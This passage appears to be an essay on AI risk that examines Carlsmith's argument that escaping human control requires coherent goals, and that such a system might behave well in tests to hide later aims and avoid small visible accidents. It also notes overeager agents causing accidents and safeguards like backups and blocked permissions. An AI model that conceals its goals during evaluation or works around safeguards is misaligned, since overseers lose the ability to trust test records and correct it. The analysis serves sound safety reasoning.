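Carlsmith's point about second attempts applies to some accidents that involve no goals. If an agent in charge of a chemical plant released a poisonous gas by mistake, the people nearby would get no second chance. But to escape human control and keep control, a system would have to take many steps toward the same end while people tried to stop it, and unrelated mistakes are very unlikely to add up to that. The largest failure Carlsmith describes therefore requires something like coherent goals, or a generator that imitates an author who has them. Carlsmith also worries that a system might deliberately behave well in tests to hide what it would do later, which would require the same thing.

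Anthropic attributes the past accidents in its internal log to overeager agents. In its account of building auto mode, it says it doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. Backups and blocked permissions can work whether an agent is overeager or pursuing its own goals, as long as it can't get around them.

Learning from small accidents depends much more on the system having no hidden goals. An agent that confuses test data with live data will probably do so on unimportant projects too, where people can find the problem before it does serious harm. A system with a goal that people would oppose has a reason to avoid small, visible accidents, so a good record on minor tasks would be weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to escape.
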